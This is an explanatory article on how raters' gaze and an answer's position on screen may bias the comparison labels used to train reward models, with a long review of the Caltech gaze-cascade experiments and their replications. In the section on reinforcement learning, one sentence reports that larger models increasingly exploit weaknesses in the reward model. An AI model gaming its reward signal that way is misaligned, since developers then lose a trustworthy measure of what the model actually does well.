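# Gaze, screen position and human preference labels in the training of AI models

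## Comparison labels, reward models and what a rater sees

A comparison label records which of two AI outputs a person, or rater, chose for the same prompt. Companies that build chatbots and other language models collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a separate reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people would choose. They then use the scores to train the language model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

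Raters compare two answers on a screen, side by side or one above the other, and look back and forth between them before choosing. Psychologists led by Shinsuke Shimojo and Claudiu Simion found that people's gaze moves toward the option they are about to choose, and that steering their gaze can shift the choice. Their subjects were not judging chatbot answers, but if raters show a similar effect, the layout of a labelling page has some effect on the labels, and possibly on the models trained on them.

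### One comparison, from prompt to label

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes NVIDIA's labelling procedure for a dataset in which each task consists of a prompt and two answers, Response 1 and Response 2. The rater first grades each answer separately on five-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The rater then compares the two answers by choosing one of seven options. Six options run from "Response 1 is much better" (recorded as −3) to "Response 2 is much better" (recorded as 3), and the seventh is for pairs in which neither answer is valid. The rater also writes a short justification.

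Wang and colleagues deliberately left zero, the tie option, off the scale to discourage raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder at small differences. A rater who sees no difference must still pick an answer, and this is when something other than the content, such as an answer's position on the page, is most likely to decide the choice.

The data company Scale AI had three to five raters judge each task independently. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each task and rounded the result. For example, if four raters record −1, 1, 2 and 2, the −1 is dropped and the other three average 1.67, which rounds to 2, meaning that Response 2 is better. The team discarded tasks on which even the three closest judgments differed by more than two points (10% of tasks) and tasks whose average rounded to zero (22%). That left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between raters,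 measured by a version of Cohen's kappa on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw judgments to 0.878 in the final set.

Some of that rise in kappa is automatic, since kappa measures agreement and the filter removes disagreement. The filter can also only catch raters who differ from one another. If most raters lean slightly toward the answer on the same side of the screen, they will agree, and their labels will pass.

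Other projects settle disagreements by vote. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, who compared pairs of long research reports. At least three experts judged every pair, the majority decided, and the organisers rotated experts across queries to reduce individual bias. Rotation does not correct for a habit that all the experts share, such as starting with the report on the left.

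### The Bradley-Terry model

Before training, the developer turns each label into a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, describe this as the standard format. It leaves out which answer was on the left, how long the rater took, and whether the rater read both answers to the end.

The reward model then has to assign scores that would explain the recorded choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write rA for the score of answer A and rB for the score of answer B. Then

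P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, and the chance that a rater chooses A is 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 69%.

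Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For one label the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen answer wins) = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))]

The lower the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, the larger the loss. In the example, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37 (with natural logarithms), if the rater chose A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater chose B. The size of the correction to the score difference equals one minus the probability the model gave to the recorded choice, which is 0.31 for A and 0.69 for B. A larger correction for an unexpected choice is sensible if that choice carries information about the answers. But if the rater clicked B only because of its position on the screen, the reward model still takes a larger correction from that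 label than from an expected one.

The formula does not include an answer's position. Statisticians can include it through a position term, a number added to the score difference to represent the advantage of one position. Without this term, training can fit a choice only by adjusting the scores of the two answers.

In practice the reward model is a large language model with a small addition. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added one layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. In one variant, they multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 for preferences labeled "slightly better", "better" and "much better". When they trained from scratch, this variant scored 92.7 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models give the better of two answers a higher score, compared with 91.5 for the unweighted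 loss. The weighting also reduces the relative influence of slight preferences, which are presumably the ones that layout can sway most easily.

### From the reward model to the trained model

The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater sees these answers, so the reward model stands in for the raters, and its mistakes can grow unless something limits them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's account of how it trained a recent model, reports that larger and more capable models increasingly tend to exploit weaknesses in the reward model. An alternative method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model, so whatever is in the labels affects the chatbot more directly.

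This stage of training once relied mainly on human comparisons. Laboratories still use them, now alongside other training signals. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data platforms to help improve its models by "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training. Neither company states in these documents how much human preference data it uses.

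*Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives a better idea of the proportions. NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models in fields such as software engineering, web search and office work, then trained the final model to imitate each teacher in its own field. Much of the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check. The software engineering teacher was rewarded when its code passed hidden tests. RLHF was the main method for the chat teacher, and the teacher for instruction-following and factuality also used some RLHF data to keep its answers helpful. NVIDIA also used a reward model to pick the best of several candidate answers when it assembled example conversations for an earlier stage. Human judgment, as imitated by reward models, therefore enters training at several points, mostly where no test can determine which answer is better.

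The reward models have changed too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which covers a smaller model in the same family, cites work in which generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones. NVIDIA still trained its generative reward model partly on human choices, including votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), such a model receives the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

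A standard Bradley-Terry reward model reads one answer at a time, so it cannot favour an answer for coming first or second. A generative reward model that reads both answers together has to read them in some order. This brings back answer order, which the three-part record had removed, and the model can have an order bias of its own on top of anything it learned from raters.

### What the eyes do, and what position might do

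An eye tracker records where on the screen a person is looking. During reading, the eyes pause on one spot, which is called a fixation, and then jump to the next, which is called a saccade. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the usual measures for single words, including the length of the first fixation, the number of fixations and the total reading time. For comparing two answers, a more useful measure is dwell time, the total time a person spends looking at one option. If a rater looks at the left answer for 24 seconds and the right answer for 16, the left answer gets 60% of the dwell time.

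Gaze bias means looking more at the option one eventually chooses than at the other. The gaze cascade is a special form of this bias, in which the likelihood of looking at the eventual choice rises during the last second or so before the decision. Both are harder to interpret with text than with pictures. A 300-word answer takes longer to read than a 150-word answer, and raters look longer at a confusing paragraph without liking it more, so a difference in dwell time between two answers may only reflect their length or difficulty.

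Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where or when it is shown, whatever its content, and it can be defined without eye tracking. Psychologists distinguish a primacy effect, which favours what comes first, from a recency effect, which favours what comes last. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper on Google DeepMind's approach to the safety of very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list both among the documented human biases that could influence raters' judgments. They think such biases probably affect raters and make it harder for a reward model to learn what people really value. They add that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on shortcuts such as "longer is better".

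For primacy and recency, the paper relies on general psychological research and does not measure raters comparing AI answers. Its list also doesn't predict which answer raters will prefer, since primacy favours the first and recency the last. The list is best treated as a reason to test whether raters show these effects. Shah and colleagues suggest, in general terms, either avoiding situations in which bias is extreme or modelling the bias and correcting for it.

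In NVIDIA's data, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, but it is hard to tell whether this gap of 5.1 percentage points needs correcting. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the raters were right, or the answer that raters read later may have made a stronger impression on them (a recency effect). "Slightly better" judgments account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. A bias that acts when raters are nearly indifferent could produce this pattern, but so could a small real advantage in quality. Showing each pair equally often in both orders (counterbalancing) would have separated the two explanations.

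### Three links that can break separately

The worry is that page layout affects where raters look, which affects what they choose, which in turn affects the reward model. Each step needs its own evidence, since showing that layout affects gaze doesn't show that gaze affects choices.

Many readers of English probably start with the answer at the top or on the left, and an eye-tracking study could quickly confirm this for a given page. But if raters read both answers in full, the starting point may make no difference to the label.

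The second link is the easiest to get wrong because two claims about gaze sound alike. The weaker claim is that gaze predicts choice, which means only that someone watching a rater's eyes could guess the click before it came. This would be true if raters looked longer at an answer because they already leaned toward it. The stronger claim is that gaze changes choice. To support it, an experimenter has to manipulate where people look and see whether their choices change.

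The third link depends on how the developer assembled the data. If each model's answers appear equally often in both positions, a modest position bias helps and hurts each model about equally, and mainly adds noise to the reward model's training labels. But if the newer model's answer is always on the right, the labels will record any advantage of the right-hand side as a preference for the newer model's writing, and the reward model will learn to reward that style.

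Screen position can also affect a rater's choice without affecting gaze. A rater who has given both answers equal attention may still remember the last one better, or click the nearer button when tired. Checking whether a set of labels is biased by position therefore doesn't require gaze data. A swap test shows the same pair again with the positions exchanged and checks whether the choice follows the content or the position. Gaze becomes important when the test finds a bias and someone has to decide what to change on the page.

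## The Shimojo and Simion experiments on gaze and preference

The claims that gaze predicts choice and that it changes choice both draw on experiments at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference* (2003), Shimojo, Simion and colleagues first recorded where people looked while they chose the more attractive of two faces. They then controlled how long people looked at each face to see whether this would influence their choice. Simion's doctoral thesis, *Orienting and Preference* (2005), includes the study and several later experiments.

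### Where people look before they choose

Two groups of 12 people rated photographs of faces from 1 (very unattractive) to 7 (very attractive). To make the choice between faces difficult, the experimenters paired faces of the same gender and race whose average ratings differed by no more than 0.25 points. Five observers then saw 19 of these pairs, with the two faces side by side. They looked for as long as they wanted and pressed one of two keys to choose the more attractive face, while a camera recorded their eyes 30 times a second.

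For each of these moments, the experimenters recorded a 1 if the observer was looking at the face he or she later chose, and a 0 if the observer was looking at the other face. They ignored moments when the observer was looking at neither. They then lined up all the trials at the key press and averaged them, moment by moment, over the last 1.67 seconds. A value of 70% half a second before the key press would mean that the observer was already looking at the face he or she would choose in 70% of the trials counted at that moment.

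The average started near 50%, which is chance, and rose to 83% by the key press. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues named this rise the gaze cascade. They found no such pattern when they lined up the trials at the moment the faces appeared, so the bias occurs at the end of the decision and doesn't seem to be a lasting first impression.

They ran four more tasks, each with five new observers. In the easy version, the two faces differed by more than 3.25 points in attractiveness. In the other three, observers chose the rounder face, the less attractive face, or the more attractive of two computer-generated abstract shapes. The last column below gives the upper level of the S-shaped curve that Simion fitted to each set of recordings.

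| Task | Pairs | Mean decision time | Looking at the eventual choice, upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attractive face, similar scores | 19 | 3.55 s | 83% |
| More attractive face, very different scores | 30 | 3.09 s | 74% |
| Rounder face | 19 | 3.17 s | 63% |
| Less attractive face | 19 | 4.63 s | 57% |
| More attractive abstract shape | 17 | 3.90 s | 94% |

Observers looked more at the eventual choice in every task, including the one about roundness, so some of the bias is unrelated to liking. Simion accepts that people may rest their eyes on whatever they have selected, perhaps to hold it in mind until they press the key. The argument that this doesn't explain the whole bias depends on the differences between tasks. In the roundness and disliking tasks the curve flattened before the key press, while in the attractiveness tasks it was still rising. Quick decisions don't explain the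 smaller biases, since observers took longest over the disliking task, which had the smallest bias.

Each task had a different group of only five observers, who each saw 19 pairs, for a total of 95 trials. One person with unusual habits could therefore have moved a whole curve. The experimenters' statistical tests compared the averaged curves, in which neighbouring points come largely from the same fixations. Small P values from such tests are weak evidence that another five people would behave the same way.

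A later experiment in the thesis partly answers this objection. Ten observers did all the face and shape tasks in one sitting while Simion and colleagues recorded their brain activity. The bias was again stronger when observers chose what they liked, though the roundness and disliking tasks gave larger biases than before, which Simion attributes to habits carrying over from one task to the next. Observers showed no bias when they only viewed a pair of faces and pressed a button to finish, so the button press alone doesn't produce one.

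Averaging across trials can also make abrupt shifts in gaze look gradual. Suppose an observer looks back and forth between two faces at random, then looks at the chosen face until pressing the key, and that this final look lasts 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds in four trials. The average likelihood of looking at the chosen face is 50% at 900 milliseconds before the key press, 62.5% at 700, 75% at 500, 87.5% at 300 and 100% at 100.

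Simion addressed this objection with an experiment using pictures of rings and watches. From about 1.5 seconds before the decision, observers' looks at the object they went on to choose became longer, on average, than their looks at the other object. A real cascade should produce this difference, but one long final look at the chosen object would too, so the analysis doesn't fully answer the objection.

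The experimenters also tested whether the cascade would disappear when people could remember a past choice. Nine observers judged 20 pairs of computer-generated faces, matched for attractiveness, and judged the same pairs again a day later. They reversed their choice in 42 of 180 trials, or 23.3%. The cascade appeared on both days, even in the reversed trials, where observers now looked increasingly at the face they had rejected the day before. Gaze therefore matched the observer's current choice rather than being drawn by some fixed feature of a face.

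Looking time is a much poorer guide to choice when there are more than two options. When eight observers chose the most attractive of four faces, the likelihood that they were looking at the face they would choose rose from about 25% (chance for four faces) to only 37.6% in the last second or so. Observers chose the face they had looked at longest in just 61 of 160 trials, so predictions based on total looking time would have been wrong more often than right.

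### Making people look longer at one face

To test whether gaze changes choice, the experimenters controlled where the observers looked. Each observer first scored 80 computer-generated faces, and a computer paired the faces that the observer had scored most similarly. The two faces in each pair then appeared one at a time, alternating, with one on the left of the screen and the other on the right. One face stayed for 900 milliseconds each time and the other for 300, and the observers had to follow them with their eyes. After 2, 6 or 12 repetitions, they chose the more attractive face. The order of the faces, and which of them stayed longer, varied at random.

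If looking time made no difference, observers would choose the longer-shown face half the time. Simion reports these results:

| Condition | Repetitions | Observers | Chose the longer-shown face | P value against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes follow faces left and right | 2 | 15 | 51.2% | 0.31 |
| Eyes follow faces left and right | 6 | 15 | 59.0% | below 0.001 |
| Eyes follow faces left and right | 12 | 13 | 59.2% | 0.005 |
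| Eyes follow faces up and down | 6 | 14 or 15 | 60.2% | below 0.0001 |
| Faces alternate in the centre, eyes still | 6 | 10 | 45.8% | 0.99 |
| Faces left and right, eyes fixed on the centre | 6 | 10 | 49.8% | 0.56 |
| Eyes follow faces, question about roundness | 6 | 10 | 51.8% | 0.30 |

(The thesis gives both 14 and 15 for the number of observers in the up-and-down condition.)

Two repetitions gave one face 1.2 seconds more viewing time than the other, with no clear effect on choices. With six repetitions, the difference was 3.6 seconds, and people chose the face they had seen for longer 59% of the time. Twelve repetitions doubled the difference to 7.2 seconds without changing choices any further, so the effect seems to level off. The up-and-down version shows that the effect doesn't depend on sideways eye movements, so placing two answers one above the other may not avoid the problem.

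In one of the three controls, the faces appeared on the left and right with the same timing, but observers kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. 49.8% chose the longer-shown face, so longer display was not enough by itself. However, these observers saw the faces only in blurred peripheral vision. The experimenters therefore ran another control with both faces in the centre, where observers could see them sharply without moving their eyes. The share choosing the longer-shown face fell to 45.8%. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues concluded that the active shift of gaze matters and that exposure alone does not produce the effect.

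Both controls remove more than eye movement. Keeping the eyes on the centre also removes sharp vision of the faces, and showing both faces in the centre also removes their separate places on the screen. A separate place may make a face easier to remember or compare, and showing a face for longer may help it only if it has that advantage. Together, the controls make a fair case that eye movement matters, but an experiment that kept the eyes still while preserving sharp vision and separate places would have made a stronger one.

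The 45.8% result deserves more attention than Simion gives it in the thesis. He calls it a weak tendency and suggests that observers tired of the face they saw more of. A P value of 0.99 for a result this far from 50% implies that the experimenters used one-sided tests, which check only for a preference for the longer-shown face. A two-sided test would give a P value of about 0.02. By the usual 0.05 threshold, observers who did not move their eyes significantly preferred the face they had seen for less time.

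In the roundness control, observers moved their eyes exactly as in the main experiment but judged which face was rounder, and 51.8% chose the longer-shown face. The control was meant to rule out a general habit of picking whatever one has looked at longest. With only ten observers, though, the reported P value implies a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 44% to 59%, so an effect almost as large as the one on attractiveness could have gone unnoticed. The evidence that gaze leaves factual judgments unchanged is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it affects preferences. This matters for comparison labels because judging which answer is more accurate is closer to judging roundness than attractiveness.

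Caltech's 2003 press release, *The length of the gaze affects human preferences, new study shows*, said that people "will typically choose" the face shown for longer, which overstates a rate of 59%. In the Bradley-Terry model, 59% corresponds to a score difference of log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If this adds to the score difference between the options themselves, it matters most when the options are close. Showing an option for longer would then raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 59%, from 69% to about 76%, or from 95% to about 96.5%.

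The experimenters chose conditions that should make an effect of gaze on preference easiest to see. They paired faces that the observer had scored similarly, and showed one face for three times as long as the other. A rater who spends 24 seconds on one answer and 16 on the other has a ratio of only 1.5 to one. Raters can also go back to the answer they have looked at less, which the observers could not do.

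### The feedback model

Shimojo, Simion and colleagues explained both sets of results by combining two older ideas. One is the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like things more simply because they have encountered them more often. Zajonc (1965), in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, supported it with correlations (words with pleasant meanings tend to be used more often) and with experiments that varied how often people saw nonsense words and symbols. In later work, people preferred irregular polygons that they had been shown too briefly to notice.

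The other idea is preferential looking, a term from research on infants. Robert Fantz measured how long babies looked at different patterns, and psychologists have since used looking time to study what babies can tell apart and what interests them. Simion takes from this work the broader principle that people look longer at what they like.

Put together, the two ideas make a loop. Looking at a face makes the observer like it a little more, and liking it more makes the observer look at it again. A small initial lean could grow in this way until it becomes a decision. The full model has two inputs: an assessment of each face against the observer's idea of an attractive face (I1), and the signal from gaze (I2). Both feed into a decision stage, and the observer chooses when their sum passes a threshold T:

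I1 + I2 > T

The decision stage also feeds back into both inputs. Shimojo, Simion and colleagues assume that a few seconds of looking can hardly change someone's idea of attractiveness, so nearly all the growth must come through gaze.

The gaze bias was larger for similar faces (83%) than for very different ones (74%), and larger still for unfamiliar shapes (94%). This might seem odd, since people need to know more about both options when a choice is hard, and so might be expected to divide their gaze more evenly. According to the model, assessment contributes little to the sum in these hard cases, so gaze has to contribute more.

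When observers had to pick the less attractive face, they looked slightly more at the face they were about to pick. This fits less well with the idea that liking drives looking, which predicts that they would look more at the other face. The simplest reading is that people look at whatever they are about to select, and that in this task liking weakened the bias by drawing their gaze toward the other face. Simion called the result surprising and suggested that people judge unattractiveness by more objective criteria, as they do roundness, but no separate experiment tested this.

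In the thesis, Simion also turned the model into equations. Let p be the gaze bias above 50%, so that p = 0.33 when observers look at the eventual choice 83% of the time. Let d be the progress toward a decision. Then

p′ = k(p − wp²)

d′ = ukp

where the prime marks the rate of change over time, and the decision comes when d reaches a fixed threshold. At first p grows in proportion to itself, which is the loop at work. The term wp² then slows the growth and stops it at p = 1/w. Simion interprets w as the pull to go back and inspect the other option, u as the strength of the positive feedback, and k as a measure of speed.

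Simion derived the first equation from the S-shaped curve already fitted to the data, so it does not test the theory independently. Any curve of that shape would satisfy it. The fitted values of u are also hard to reconcile with the original explanation, in which feedback should be strongest when people choose what they like. The value was 60 for the attractive shapes, which had the largest cascade, and 69 for the disliked faces, which had the smallest. The equations instead account for the shapes' large cascade through a low value of w. Simion described the model as speculative. *Stimulus exposure and gaze bias*, by Glaholt and Reingold, later reproduced the gaze bias but contradicted the model's predictions.

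### A small window and a blank screen

Because the cascade lasts only one second, observers may already have decided and be looking at the face they chose while they move a finger to respond. Simion and Shimojo (2006), in *Early interactions between orienting, visual sampling and decision making in facial preference*, tried to lengthen the decision. They hid both faces behind a blank screen and let observers see only a small circle wherever they were looking, enough for one eye or a nose. Observers had to build up each face from memory, and the time they needed rose from three or four seconds to an average of 35 seconds for judging attractiveness and 29 for roundness.

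When observers judged attractiveness, the gaze bias now began about 7.5 seconds before the key press and reached 84%. When they judged roundness, it began less than a second before and reached 75%. Simion and Shimojo argued that nobody needs 7.5 seconds to press a key, so observers could not have finished deciding before the bias began. The difference between the tasks is large, but it rests on seven observers in one and four in the other.

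The cascade took up about a fifth of the 35-second decision, compared with roughly a quarter to a third in the original task. The experiment makes it unlikely that the bias is only a last glance before the key press, but it doesn't show that looking created the preference. Observers who had begun to favour one face may have kept looking at it to explore it further and confirm what they thought.

Reading two chatbot answers is more like viewing two faces through a small window than like glancing at them whole, because a reader also takes in a little at a time and has to remember the rest. But all of the Caltech experiments used pictures. An observer with a small window can explore a face in any order, while a reader's eyes largely follow the order of the words. Experiments on faces therefore can't show how much of a gaze cascade would remain visible in reading.

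Simion and Shimojo (2007), in *Interrupting the cascade*, tested what happens when the faces vanish in the middle of a decision. The thesis version of the experiment had six observers and 240 trials, and the faces stayed on the screen for a random time between 0.8 and 5 seconds. In 128 trials, the observers decided while the faces were still there. The usual cascade preceded the key press, but the gaze bias toward the chosen face then fell, even though that face stayed in view for another 1.2 seconds on average. This counts against the idea that people simply keep looking at a face they like. The model also had to change, because a loop between looking and liking should continue after the choice. Simion proposed that the loop operates only until the decision becomes conscious.

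In the other 112 trials, the faces disappeared before observers decided, so they chose while facing a blank screen. They looked more and more at the place where the face they were about to choose had been, in a short cascade over roughly the last 400 milliseconds. Simion and Shimojo concluded that gaze is part of the decision process and has to finish even when there is nothing left to see.

Looking at an empty patch of screen, however, gives no further exposure to the face that was there, so mere exposure, which is supposed to make people like what they look at, cannot operate in its ordinary form. Either looking at the remembered place strengthens the memory of the face, which these experiments did not test, or the eyes were following a preference that had already formed. In the second case, gaze during the blank-screen cascade would predict the choice without changing it.

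Shimojo thought that probably neither the gaze nor the decision comes first, according to *Knowing What You Like* (Woo, 2007), an article for Caltech's magazine. He thought the brain might have reached an internal decision before the cascade began, and he saw no way to measure the exact moment of a choice. He compared the process to a snowball that grows as it rolls downhill until the person becomes aware of having decided. If he is right, better recordings of natural looking will not separate cause from effect.

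## Whether looking causes liking: replications and rival explanations

Replications of the Caltech recordings show that gaze reliably predicts choice, but not whether making people look longer at something changes what they choose. Later experiments mostly find that making people look longer does change their choices when they are choosing what they like. The effect is smaller than the original 59%, though, and may have little to do with eye movements.

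### Gaze predicts choice

Van der Cruyssen, Ben-Shakhar and colleagues (2023), in *The validation of online webcam-based eye-tracking*, repeated the face task online, using participants' own webcams as eye trackers. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data. Of the 152 people they recruited, 136 remained after exclusions (the abstract gives 134). Each participant saw 18 pairs of similarly attractive faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair.

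In the last 100 milliseconds before the key press, participants were looking at the chosen face 62% of the time. The average was above 50% by about two thirds of the standard deviation between participants (d = 0.65). This is a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions, and far too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size.

The replication's 62% is also much smaller than the original 83%. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues replicated three eye-tracking effects online and report that all three shrank by 20 to 27%. They seem to have compared the raw percentages, since 62 is about 25% less than 83. But someone looking at random would score 50%, and measured from that baseline, the bias fell from 33 percentage points to 12, or by almost two thirds.

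Webcam error explains part of the fall from 83% to 62%. When the software assigns looks to the wrong face, the average moves toward 50%. To account for the whole fall, it would have to pick the wrong face about 32% of the time. Errors that frequent are possible, since the faces were only 173 pixels wide and the researchers had to shift the dividing line between them by an average of 119 pixels to correct for mistakes in locating gaze. The original 83%, which came from five observers, may also have been too high.

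With more options, looking time can predict choices better than Simion's experiment with four faces suggested. In *Predicting preference from fixations*, Glaholt, Wu and Reingold (2009) had eight people choose the most attractive of eight faces. Participants chose the face they had looked at longest in 65.2% of trials, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Eight other people choosing among company logos did so in 67.8% of trials. The chosen face had the longest viewing time over the first four looks in only 24% of trials, and over the last four in 56%. Much of the predictive power therefore comes late in a trial, when people may already have decided.

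### Making people look longer

The closest repetition of the Caltech timing experiment comes from research on what makes a face seem alive. In *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, Saito, Motoki and colleagues (2023) turned photographs of faces into realistic cartoons and paired those of similar attractiveness. The faces in each pair alternated between the left and right of the screen six times, with the same timing as in the Caltech experiment. Separate groups of students then answered different questions about the faces.

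| Question | Participants | Chose the longer-shown face | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which face do you prefer? | 61 | 57.0% | 54.7 to 59.4% |
| Which face seems more animate? | 43 | 53.9% | 51.9 to 55.9% |
| Which face is rounder? | 29 | 49.9% | 46.4 to 53.4% |

The preference result is close to the original 59%. The roundness result is more informative than the Caltech control, which had only ten observers.

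However, Saito and colleagues did not directly test the difference between preference and roundness. Their main model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs of faces, gives an odds ratio of 1.71 for preference (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.19) and 0.98 for roundness (0.61 to 1.58), where 1 means that longer viewing has no effect. A rough test of the difference, based on these figures, gives a P value of about 0.04. Longer viewing probably affects preferences more than judgments of roundness, but one more study could change that conclusion.

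There is less support for the original claim that people have to move their eyes for looking to affect liking. Nittono and Wada (2009), in *Gaze shifts do not affect preference judgments of graphic patterns*, showed unfamiliar patterns in the centre of the screen, where the Caltech researchers had also shown pictures in one of their controls. Participants tended to prefer the pattern they had seen for longer. Bird, Lauwereyns and Crawford (2012) likewise found that longer viewing biased choices whether or not people shifted their gaze.

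Saito and colleagues studied this question in a preregistered online experiment with 205 participants, who judged which face was more animate or rounder. Some participants saw the faces alternate between left and right, which required eye movements, while others saw them in the centre. The planned analysis found no significant effect of viewing time, eye movement or type of question, and no significant interaction between them. In an unplanned analysis of each group separately, participants chose the face shown longer as more animate in 54.9% of trials with eye movements and 53.4% without. They chose it as rounder in 50.5% and 50.7% of trials, respectively.

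Saito and colleagues suggest that exposure matters and eye movement may not. Their second study supports this only weakly, because the planned analysis found no effect and the participants didn't judge preference. Together with the two earlier studies, though, it makes viewing time a more likely cause of liking than eye movement. The distinction matters little in practice for raters, since they can't read an answer without looking at it.

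A single extra look may not be enough to change a choice. In *The effect of gaze-contingent stimulus elimination on preference judgments*, Morii and Sakagami (2015) had eight people choose between pairs of abstract figures on a display controlled by an eye tracker. The computer picked one figure in each pair as the target. After a participant had looked at both figures, it removed them once the participant looked back at the target. If the last look made people like a figure more, they should have chosen the target more than half the time. They chose it 49.1% of the time. The spread between participants implies a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 52%, so an effect as large as the one on preference in Saito and colleagues' study is unlikely.

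Morii and Sakagami ran a second experiment with eight other people and no preset target. The figures vanished as soon as the participant looked back at either one, and participants chose the figure they had looked at last 57.5% of the time. So the last look predicted the choice when participants looked where they wanted, but waiting to remove the figures until they looked at a preset one did not make them choose it.

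The experiments used only eight figures, so participants saw the same pairs repeatedly, and they chose the same figure about 80% of the time. With preferences this stable, a small effect of looking would be hard to detect.

### Rival explanations of the gaze bias

Shimojo and Simion's feedback loop is one of at least three explanations for why people look more at what they choose. Another is that people look at whatever best fits the question they have to answer. A third is that they decide first and then look at their choice while preparing to respond. These explanations make different predictions.

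| Explanation | Gaze bias in different tasks | Effect of making people look longer |
|---|---|---|
| Looking increases liking, and liking attracts gaze | Largest when people choose what they like | Makes them more likely to choose the option |
| People look at what fits the question | Similar for liking and for other judgments | None, unless longer viewing reveals something relevant |
| People look at their choice after deciding | Similar in every task, mostly in the last look | None |

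Several experiments have found nearly the same bias in tasks that don't involve liking. Glaholt and Reingold asked people to choose either the photograph they preferred or the most unusual one, and the bias was almost identical. They argue that people examine the options selectively, giving more time to those that seem to meet the criterion, whether that is attractiveness or something else.

In *The effect of order of dwells on the first dwell gaze bias*, Onuma, Penwannakul and colleagues (2017) had 21 participants choose the face they preferred in one block of trials and the rounder face in another. Participants looked at the first face for about the same time whether or not they went on to choose it, but they looked at the second face longer if they went on to choose it. Selective looking therefore seems to require comparing the options, which a person can do only after seeing both. The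 bias toward the chosen face did not differ significantly in size between the two tasks.

Experiments that also ask people to choose what they dislike give the feedback loop more support. Schotter, Berry and colleagues (2010) found a larger gaze bias for liking than for disliking. Mitsuda and Glaholt (2014), in *Gaze bias during visual preference judgments*, confirmed this with 48 students who each did both tasks, using pairs of faces and pairs of scenes. In the liking task, the last look and the one before it were both longer if they fell on the chosen picture, whereas in the disliking task this was true only of the last look.

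The loop predicts this pattern, but Mitsuda and Glaholt also offer a simpler explanation. In everyday life, people choose what they like more often than what they dislike, so they may find the relevant information faster when deciding what they like. Consistent with this, the disliking decisions took longer. Everyday practice could then produce an earlier and larger bias without any feedback from looking to liking.

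Mitsuda and Glaholt tested the loop more directly by comparing faces and scenes. Shimojo and colleagues had found that people tend to prefer familiar faces but new scenes. If looking at a scene makes people like it less, the loop should weaken, and the gaze bias should be smaller for scenes than for faces. But the overall bias was about the same for both, and people were slightly more likely to look last at the chosen picture when it was a scene.

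Glaholt and Reingold tested the link between exposure and liking by showing participants some pictures in advance, then having them choose among eight, four of which were familiar. If the loop explained preference, the earlier exposure should have increased both the gaze bias and the chance of choosing a familiar picture. Instead, the gaze bias shrank, and participants were no more likely to choose familiar pictures than new ones. This is evidence against the loop as a general account of preference, although exposure before a decision may work differently from exposure during it.

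The bias may not be specific to vision. *Taken Last, Selected First* reports a similar bias when people compare things by touch. *The Tell-Tale Look* notes that what people like and what they plan to choose can differ, especially when they buy things, and that researchers disagree about which of the two gaze reveals. Recordings of raters' eye movements would be ambiguous in the same way, because a rater may like one answer but choose the other if the instructions put accuracy first.

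Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) make the best-developed case for the third explanation in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*. They reanalysed several experiments in which hungry participants rated snack foods and then chose between pairs of them. Many researchers explain such choices with a model in which people gather evidence about both foods but give less weight to the value of the one they aren't looking at. Zylberberg and colleagues derived two predictions from this model.

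Two predictions of the idea that looking multiplies the value of a food did not hold. The first was that the last look should matter more when both foods are appealing, because there is more value to multiply, but it was no more closely related to the choice in those cases. The second was that when people choose the food they had rated lower, they should have spent more extra time looking at it than people usually spend on their choice, because the looking had to overcome the difference in value. The extra time on the chosen food was about the same whether or not the choice agreed with the ratings.

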